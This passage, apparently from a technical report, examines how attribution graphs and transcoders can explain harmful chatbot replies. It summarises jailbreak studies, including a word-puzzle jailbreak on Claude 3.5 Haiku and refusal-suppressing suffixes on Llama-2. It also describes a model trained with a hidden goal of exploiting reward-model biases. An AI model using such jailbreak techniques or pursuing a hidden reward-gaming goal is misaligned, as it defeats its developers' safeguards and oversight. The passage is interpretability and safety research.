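One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If we take the error as a share of the squared length of the true change, the two measures are linked:

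error = r² − 2rc + 1

Here c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one. With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. So the published figures are consistent with the local replacement model getting the size about right and the direction somewhat wrong. They would also fit if the predicted change were only 60 per cent as long as the true one, with the same c.

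The match gets worse with each further layer. The direction of the predicted change becomes less accurate gradually, but errors in its size grow so large that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. If the predicted change were three times too long with the same cosine similarity, the error would rise from 0.4 to 5.2. They suspect the fixed normalisation denominators are responsible.

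Larger CLTs reconstruct the layers more accurately than smaller ones, but they predicted the direction of an intervention's effects slightly less accurately and the size much less accurately. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as accurately as CLTs. A developer therefore can't assume that the transcoder with the lowest reconstruction error will best predict an intervention's effects.

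This matters for a harmful reply because the relevant features may be many layers from the output. If a "dangerous request" feature is in the middle of the network, the graph may correctly show that suppressing the feature would make the harmful token more likely. But the graph would not reliably show whether the probability would rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent or to 50 per cent.

### Why the case studies still succeed

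Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with their successful case studies. One reason is that the case studies used an easier test. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, over the range of layers where this had the largest effect, and checked only whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. They call this validation very coarse and say that a graph should ideally predict the effect of changing any feature at any layer.

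Der and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders and also found that direction is easier to predict than size. They tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. The predicted sign was correct for at least 95 per cent of these edges in every graph, even though the predictions correlated less well with the size of the effects as conversations grew longer. If a developer reports only that each effect had the expected sign, the graph could therefore still be inaccurate.

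### The analyst's choices

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often have to use negative multiples of a feature's normal activation to change the prediction meaningfully. In the acronym example, suppressing the group that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect at a factor of −1 but a clear effect at −5. They explain that the A group contains only one feature, whereas a similar group for the letter D contains six, and that the A group acts on the output indirectly. When they add a feature that was inactive, they often set it well above its typical activation.

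They suspect that strong steering is necessary because their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. This is plausible if several features share a role and the transcoder has learned only some of them. But transcoder features never have negative activations in normal use, so a factor of −5 pushes the network strongly against the feature's direction and may put it in a state that no prompt would produce. A change in output at −5 but not at 0 is weaker evidence that the feature's normal activity caused the original output than a change at 0 would be.

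The analyst also chooses the range of layers. For the acronym diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that suppressed the logit most. Suppose an analyst tries four steering factors with each of five ranges, and an irrelevant group has a 5 per cent chance of producing a convincing effect each time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the chance would be lower, but reporting only the best of 20 results still exaggerates the evidence.

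An analyst can reasonably try several ranges if they first predict how the effect should change across them. In the acronym graph, "Analytics" features act on the output mainly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore predicted that, as they extended the range, the effect would stop growing before layer 13 and then shrink, because the range would begin to block those later features. They could then check the whole curve against this prediction instead of picking its highest point.

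Changing a whole group of features at once can also obscure which ones matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that CLT features can have different causal effects even when similar text activates them and they promote similar tokens. If changing a "dangerous request" group of six features has the predicted effect, one feature may have caused all of it.

A result can easily seem to confirm an explanation after the fact, as happened when Ameisen and colleagues tested addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model normally answers 95 to "36+59", but it answered 98 when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The final 8 is what you get from adding 9 to itself, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given a number ending in 2, since 6+6=12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues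 warn readers not to take the explanation of the first answer too seriously.

Faithfulness tests are also sensitive to experimental choices when they don't involve transcoders. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identified six ways in which tests that remove parts of a network often differ. They re-examined three published circuits and found that measures of faithfulness depended heavily on these details.

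### Random features as controls

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic feature groups with random features in 44,596 interventions, each meant to replace one answer with another. For state capitals, they suppressed features for one state and amplified features for another. An intervention counted as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

For every pair of answers, they also changed random sets of features from outside the relevant groups, keeping the number of features in each layer the same. They let attention patterns change, so holding those patterns fixed could not have guaranteed any of the effects.

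| Type of answer | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

They also tried choosing the most influential features in the graph regardless of label, matching the total influence of the labelled groups. This succeeded for at most 7.1 per cent of pairs in any category, so the labels provided information that influence alone did not.

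The success rates for the labelled groups are best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, if the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. They also searched when testing the random sets, so the comparison is reasonable, but a single attempt with fixed settings would succeed less often. The experiment tests whether the groups represent what their labels suggest, not whether the edges between the groups are correct.

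For someone investigating a harmful reply, the most important result may be that random features easily suppressed the original answer. In three of the four categories, they suppressed it more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new answer. If suppressing a "poison" group cuts the probability of the harmful token from 60 to 20 per cent, but suppressing random groups of the same size cuts it to 15 per cent, the label does not explain the drop.

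### A stricter test of one harmful reply

A stricter test would fix the predictions, steering factor and layers before the developer touches the conversation that caused the incident. In the earlier example of the nurse and the lethal dose, suppose the graph shows "medical professional" features activating "clinical advice" features, which activate "state a dose" features, which raise the harmful token. The developer could choose the settings on similar conversations and then write down predictions for removing the "medical professional" features:

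| What the developer measures | Prediction | Value as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clinical advice" features | weaker | very little, because the edge is direct |
| "State a dose" features | at least 30% weaker | tests a knock-on effect |
| Harmful token | probability at least halves | tests the effect on the output |
| "Numbered list" features | change by less than 10% | tests whether the effect is specific |

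The thresholds are examples, but choosing them in advance prevents the developer from treating any small fall as a success. The developer should use a factor of 0 as the main test, since the question is what the features contributed at their normal strength. They could report results at −1 and −5 separately. Repeating the test without freezing attention would show whether the effect persists when the attention patterns can change in response to the intervention.

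The developer should then repeat the intervention with random groups that match the labelled one in layers, token positions and number of features. Matching the length of the vector that each group adds to the stream would also help, because a larger disturbance might have a larger effect whatever it represents. If the labelled group were no different from the controls, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of producing the largest effect when compared with 99 random groups, and a 1 in 4 chance when compared with only three.

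### Goodfire's replication on a known mechanism

Another way to check circuit tracing is to apply it to a mechanism that researchers have already studied by other means. Goodfire did this with the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, in which the model should continue the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

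Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and built a graph for this prompt. It selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs, then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. For each version, it calculated which final years each feature promoted or suppressed.

Several of the features promoted larger numbers. But the feature with the strongest edge to the output "18" mostly promoted numbers above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison.

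Other features seemed unrelated to the task or unhelpful. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, and also activated before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

Goodfire calls the result somewhat less clean than the earlier account. It suggests that combining many prompts might remove some distracting features, since the 2023 study chose its neurons using statistics from several prompts. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues write that the narrow features probably result from training transcoders to be sparse.

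Goodfire reports no experiments that changed these features in GPT-2. It used their decoder vectors to calculate their direct effects on the output, which leaves out interactions with later layers. The replication therefore shows that a CLT can find features related to a known task, but not that GPT-2 uses the steps in the graph. One way to test this would be to suppress the even-number feature, which should make odd years more likely if GPT-2 uses it.

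Repeating an analysis with different units can also help. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of the CLT case studies using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and obtained similar results. The agreement makes it less likely that the original finding was just a product of the transcoder, though the two studies examined different networks.

### What a passed test supports

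If the nurse example passed the stricter test, the developer could say that the "medical professional" features helped produce the harmful token on this prompt. If the "state a dose" features also weakened as predicted, the developer would have evidence for the path through them. Neither result would show that other features, or whatever the error nodes contain, were unimportant.

The size of the effect doesn't measure the group's share of responsibility either. Suppose the harmful token requires both a claim to be a nurse and a question about dosage. Removing either group of features would eliminate the token, so each group would seem to account for all of it. If either alone were enough to produce the token, removing one group would change nothing, even though both had contributed. Ameisen and colleagues make the related point that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary,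 especially when several work in parallel.

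## From one traced token to a whole harmful completion

Even a path that passes a strict test explains only one token. A harmful reply may contain hundreds, and the system samples each of them from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. The probability of a reply x₁, …, xₙ is therefore a product:

P(reply) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and an attribution graph helps to explain one of those factors. Suppose a reply has five tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.9, 0.95, 0.6 and 0.99. The whole reply has a probability of about 1 per cent, mainly because its first token was so unlikely. Even if the last token named a poison, a graph of it would explain only why that token was almost certain to follow the first four.

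Tracing every token is possible but impractical. At about two hours per graph, a 400-token reply would take roughly 800 hours to work through. A developer therefore has to pick a few tokens, and that choice largely determines what the explanation is about.

### The reply's own words as inputs

An attribution graph for the fiftieth token in a reply treats the first 49 as inputs, alongside the user's words, so it doesn't show why the model wrote them. If a chatbot has already written "To prepare the poison,", the graph for the next word may trace mostly back to that phrase. It could accurately explain that word without explaining why the chatbot began the sentence.

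The replacement score hides the problem because it counts influence as traced if the path ends at any earlier token, including those the model wrote. Suppose the score is 0.70, of which 0.55 comes from the reply so far and 0.15 from the user's message. The developer has then traced only 15 per cent of the influence back to the user's message. The score is easy to split this way because the calculation already gives the influence of every token.

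The developer can then trace the influential words in the reply, each with its own graph. But two linked graphs are weaker evidence than one continuous path, because the earlier graph explains only why a word was probable, and the later one takes that word as input. To test whether the word mattered, the developer can replace it with another plausible word, let the model continue, and check whether the new continuations are still harmful.

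### Choosing a token

The first word of the reply is an obvious candidate. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) measured how much depends on it in Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Each was a harmful request followed by a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to prevent a refusal.

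From 100 such prompts, they identified a circuit that led the model to start its reply with words such as "Sure". The circuit contained 5 per cent of the roughly 1.6 million connections among the network's attention heads and MLP layers. They removed it while the model wrote its first token, then let the intact model finish the reply. For comparison, they tried a random first token.

| Change to the first token | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, harmful requests in general |
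| --- | --- | --- |
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| Circuit for one answer token removed | 36% | 54% |
| Circuit for three answer tokens removed | 48% | 80% |

A random first token was enough to bring back more than a quarter of the refusals, so the opening clearly matters. The circuit's own contribution is less clear, because the rise from 28 to 36 per cent is only four replies out of 50. Without the circuit, the model also almost always began with the same repetitive tokens, and it wrote nonsense if the circuit stayed removed for the rest of the reply. Removing the circuit may simply have forced an opening that tends to lead to a refusal. The method has no error nodes because it uses no transcoders, but it finds what 100 prompts have in common rather than what happened in one reply.

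The first harmful detail, such as the name of a chemical, is a better target if the developer wants to know where the information came from. The graph may lead back to a document the user pasted in, or to subject features that the user's question activated. But the model may already have been committed to answering by that point.

The developer can find where the model could still have refused by cutting the reply off at different points, sampling perhaps 50 continuations from each, and counting the refusals. If the refusal rate falls sharply after a particular word, that word is worth tracing. Fifty samples give only a rough estimate, since a measured rate of 10 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 21 per cent. The developer can also check where refusal features were active. Lindsey and colleagues built graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that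 were consistently influential when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

The computation that determines a word can also happen well before the word appears. In one example, Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", and the graph of that word led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. The researchers could change the final word by steering these features, but only at the line break. A graph of a harmful detail might likewise reveal a plan formed several words earlier. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so a graph that shows no plan is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

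### Probability and the random draw

If a harmful token had a probability of 2 per cent and 10,000 users sent the same prompt, about 200 of them would receive it. The graph can't explain why those particular users received it, but a developer can use it to investigate why the probability was 2 per cent and not close to zero.

The sampling settings may be part of the answer. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before calculating probabilities. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a refusal has a 98 per cent probability and the harmful token has the other 2 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds against the harmful token rise from 49 to 1 to 49² to 1, and its probability falls to about 0.04 per cent. The network and its graph would be the same in both cases, but only about one-fiftieth as many users would receive the harmful token at the lower temperature.

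The *circuit-tracer* library can also leave out an unlikely token, because by default it traces only enough of the most likely tokens to cover 95 per cent of the probability. If the four most likely tokens had probabilities of 60, 30, 6 and 2 per cent, it would trace the first three and leave out the fourth. The PyPI page for version 0.5.0 lists a demonstration of how to choose other targets, which can be particular logits or directions. A direction can represent the difference between two tokens.

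### Compliance against refusal

That difference is often the most useful target, because the developer usually wants to know why the model complied instead of refusing. Suppose a token that begins a compliant answer has a probability of 0.6, and one that begins a refusal has 0.3. The difference between their logits is

z(comply) − z(refuse) = ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the difference unchanged, so it avoids the problem with describing a contribution as a share of one logit. Each source's contribution to the difference is its edge to the compliant token minus its edge to the refusal token. The contributions might add up like this:

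| Source | Contribution to the difference |
| --- | --- |
| Features and tokens that favour complying | +5.00 |
| Features and tokens that favour refusing | −5.21 |
| Error nodes | +0.90 |
| Total | +0.69 |

The contributions of the readable nodes add up to −0.21, which favours refusal. The model leaned towards complying only because of the error nodes, even though they supply just 8 per cent of the input by absolute size. If no errors fed into the features themselves, the replacement score for this target would be 0.92, and a reader might think the graph explained nearly all of the compliance.

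The replacement score could also be much lower without changing the result. If the readable contributions were +0.50 and −0.71, they would still add up to −0.21, but the score would be 0.57.

Because the readable total is negative, the developer can't explain the compliance by pointing to the features. The total doesn't show that the network favoured refusal, because the errors are also part of the network's computation, which the transcoder failed to capture. The table also counts only direct contributions. Errors in earlier layers may have activated some of the features, so the readable part may itself depend on computation the developer can't read.

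The developer also needs to choose the two tokens carefully. A refusal might begin with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", but "I" might also begin a helpful answer. Sampling a few continuations after each token would show whether it leads to the kind of response the developer expects.

### A jailbreak that Haiku began to answer

In their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced several tokens of one harmful reply. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle, asked how to make one, and told the model to answer immediately. Haiku wrote the hidden word, began a sentence of instructions, and then wrote "However" and refused to give details.

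To see how Haiku refused the same request without the puzzle, they first traced the "I" that began the refusal. Features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. These activated features for dangerous requests, which led to a refusal.

In the graph of the first word of the jailbreak reply, by contrast, separate paths each worked out one part of the hidden word and met only at the output. No feature in the graph represented the weapon, so Haiku could not recognise the danger until it had written the word. It also gave misspelled versions a probability of about 10 per cent, as one might expect if it was assembling the letters separately. A developer who traced only this word would learn how Haiku produced it but not why Haiku went on to answer.

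Once the word was in the reply, Haiku could have refused, but it restated the request. The graphs of the next few words showed mainly copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal, and couldn't show why the refusal features had stayed off. The researchers therefore looked at the activations directly and found two plausible refusal features that were weakly active on the hidden word, at about 30 and 10 per cent of their highest levels on the plain request.

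The researchers suspected that Haiku had represented the weapon and the request for instructions separately, without combining them into a request to make the weapon. To test this, they activated one of the features for making the weapon as soon as Haiku had written the weapon's name. Features for harmful requests then became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon raised the probability of a refusal to no more than 6 per cent. This difference supports their hypothesis, but they had to set the feature to ten times the activation it reached later, and the refusal appeared only when they let the attention patterns change.

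After Haiku had restated the request, the features for making the weapon were active at roughly 80 per cent of their level on the plain request. Haiku usually carried on anyway. The researchers examined the probabilities at successive points:

| Point in the reply | Chance of turning to a refusal |
| --- | --- |
| After the hidden word | negligible |
| After restating the request | about 5% |
| After the next verb | about 30% of completions |
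| After the first ingredient | very low until the clause or sentence ended |

If every reply that passed the second point reached the third, about a third of replies would have switched to refusing before naming an ingredient (1 − 0.95 × 0.70). The published reply was therefore one of several likely outcomes. With one word of the puzzle changed, Haiku was highly likely to refuse right after restating the request.

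The graph of "However" suggested why the refusal came when it did. Features for harmful requests combined with features for the start of a new sentence to promote "However". Another group of refusal features suppressed it and promoted "I", which would have begun a more direct refusal. Consistent with this, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective when the researchers changed the prompt to discourage sentence breaks.

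Switching off the new-sentence features had opposite effects depending on whether the attention patterns were frozen. With the patterns frozen, "However" mostly disappeared and Haiku refused directly. When the patterns could change, Haiku kept complying. The features therefore seem to help trigger the refusal by changing where the attention heads attend, a part of the mechanism that the graph leaves out.

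A developer who looked only at the frozen result might conclude that the new-sentence features affected the wording of the refusal but not whether Haiku refused. Even a partial explanation of two sentences required graphs of about five tokens in the reply, a comparison prompt, several interventions and a check of the alternatives at each position. Attention's role remained unexplained.

### Checking one graph against many completions

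A developer who traces only one token can still test the explanation on whole replies. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies during training, by exploiting known biases in their scoring. One supposed bias favoured replies that told the user to call the emergency services whenever the subject was law.

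After listing some law schools, the model abruptly changed the subject. The researchers traced only the first word after the list. In the graph, features for reward-model biases combined with features for law to promote openings such as "remember". These combined features also activated features for reporting emergencies and others for encouraging people to vote.

The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from that point. Of these, 42 per cent told the user to call the emergency services and 56 per cent encouraged voting. When the researchers suppressed the bias features, those shares fell to 6 per cent and zero. The graph of one word had contained the beginnings of both kinds of continuation, which depended on the same features.

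For a harmful reply, the developer could suppress the features that the graph identifies and count harmful completions with and without them. A fall as large as this one, from 49 in 50 to 3 in 50, would be unlikely to happen by chance. The developer would still need to suppress random features as a control. Even zero harmful completions in 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, which is far too high for a deployed chatbot.

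Developers can also change the prompt. In the earlier cosine problem, the graph indicated that Haiku had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggestion, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. When Haiku was given a square root it could work out for itself, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. If a graph attributes a harmful reply to one phrase in the user's message, the developer can change that phrase and see whether the whole reply changes.

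### How often a graph gives a useful answer

The jailbreak is one of the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The estimate is informal. The researchers say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely, and they used their own judgement to decide which explanations were satisfying. They had also built the tools, and they studied one network using prompts they had chosen. An outsider with a smaller transcoder and a long, strange conversation might do worse, while a better transcoder could raise the rate.

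The chance of explaining a whole reply may be lower than one in four. If a developer needed useful graphs for three tokens, and each had an independent one-in-four chance, the developer would get all three less than 2 per cent of the time. The real figure should be higher because tokens in the same reply share a prompt and many features, so their chances are not independent. But some tokens will probably be much harder to explain than others.

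Failing to find a computation in the graphs is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could well miss the computation that matters for safety. If the graphs of a harmful reply show no sign that the model recognised the danger, the developer shouldn't conclude that the model failed to recognise it.

### Looking for a pattern across jailbreaks

One case study can't show whether other jailbreaks work in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) looked for a pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat by pairing 30 attack prompts with harmless ones and comparing the graphs. Four of the attacks succeeded.

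Of their four measures, the one that best predicted success was path rerouting. They took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph and calculated how much each changed under attack:

R(p) = |A(p, attack) − A(p, harmless)| / A(p, harmless)

Here A(p) is the product of the edge weights along path p. A rerouting score of 0.5 means that path strengths changed by half on average. The score correlated with success at 0.46 (p-value 0.010). Wagle and colleagues infer from this that successful jailbreaks route the computation around a model's safety features without switching them off.

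Four successes are too few to support that conclusion. The paper also states that only path rerouting has a confidence interval that excludes zero, but its table shows that two of the other measures do too, with intervals of 0.010 to 0.483 and −0.227 to −0.003.

The most striking result comes from 11 prompts that moved from a harmless subject to a harmful one through a shared idea. All four successful attacks had rerouting scores of 0.88 or more, and all seven failures scored 0.67 or less. A random ordering would rank the four successes highest one time in 330. However, the researchers singled out this group while analysing the same 30 prompts, and they added one successful attack that their own rule had placed in another category.

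A larger test added 500 pairs, but the harmless and attack prompts in each pair were about unrelated subjects. Their graphs had no paths in common, so every rerouting score was zero and the larger sample couldn't test the finding. Even in the original pairs, the attack prompt asked for something different from the harmless one, so some of the rerouting may reflect the change of subject and not the attack.

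The labels are another weakness, because the study generated only ten tokens per reply. Two successful attacks have published openings that could also begin a refusal: "As a responsible and ethical AI language" and "As an engineering consultant, I must point". According to the paper, both replies went on to give technical content. But Haiku's reply to the word puzzle shows that a refusal can come a full sentence later, so ten tokens are often too few to tell whether the model refused.

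Wagle and colleagues report that, on ten samples, the average KL divergence between their replacement and the network was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. They present the 0.0014 as evidence of a faithful approximation, but adding the errors back makes the outputs match regardless of what the transcoders have learned.

The second figure is more informative, and it shows an extremely poor match. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a substitute that gave every token the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln(32,000), or about 10.4 (assuming natural logarithms). Without its error nodes, the replacement had a divergence more than four times that high. Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, fewer than the 11,008 neurons in the layer it imitated. The main results don't include the share of influence that came from error nodes, but because the match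 was so poor, the errors probably carried much of the computation.

The graphs also cover only the early part of a 32-layer network. The paper's discussion of limitations mentions both the first ten layers and layers 0 to 5. Yet in its analysis of activations, harmful and harmless requests were most clearly separated at layer 15, the deepest layer it examined.

The interventions didn't stop any of the four successful attacks. In each case, the researchers switched off the three features that the attack had activated most strongly, and the model still didn't refuse. They suggest that jailbreaks spread their effects over many features. That doesn't fit one of the four cases, where the attack had activated only three new features, so the intervention should have removed them all. It is equally plausible that the features had little to do with the attack's success. The researchers nevertheless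 claim in the abstract that targeted interventions improved the model's robustness.

### Graphs of longer reasoning

Researchers have used graphs on longer outputs mainly to check a model's written step-by-step reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes a classifier that uses one graph per step to predict which steps in the reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are faulty. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random faulty step above a random correct one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The alternatives to the classifier use the output probabilities or the network's activations instead of graphs.

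| Task | Graph classifier | Best alternative | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| School maths problems in words | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors, but the signs of an error differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57 per cent on the word problems, worse than the best alternative. Harmful replies vary far more than sums do, so a classifier trained on one kind of jailbreak might easily miss another.

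In one example, the model multiplied before it had finished adding the numbers inside the brackets. The graph contained a highly active feature for multiplication, and switching it off led the model to do the steps in the right order. The graph helped the researchers find this repair, but they ran their analysis on a version of the network with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the same repair might not work in the original.

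Building a graph for every token takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The step-by-step method ran out of memory on two of their four datasets, and they reduced the computation by selecting a few tokens in each sentence.

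They first discard the tokens where the model had little uncertainty. For each one left, they substitute a different token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure two changes: how much the meaning of the sentence shifts (D_sent) and how much the model's later predictions shift (D_pred). They then score the token:

N = λ D_sent + (1 − λ) D_pred

importance = N × (1 + βH)

H is the model's uncertainty at that point, and λ and β are settings. The method rescales N and H to between 0 and 1 before using them in the second formula. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens and traces back from the last of them. This cut the number of traced tokens by 62 to 69 per cent. The resulting detector was right about 69 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a language model that judged the written reasoning alone.

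The selection rule would suit a harmful reply because it favours words that change what follows. A developer could replace D_sent with the change in the share of harmful continuations. The rest of the method is less suitable, because Shen and colleagues keep only the features on the selected tokens of the traced sentence. That may be enough for a detector, but a graph built this way would omit the features on the user's message, where an investigator would look for the cause of the reply.
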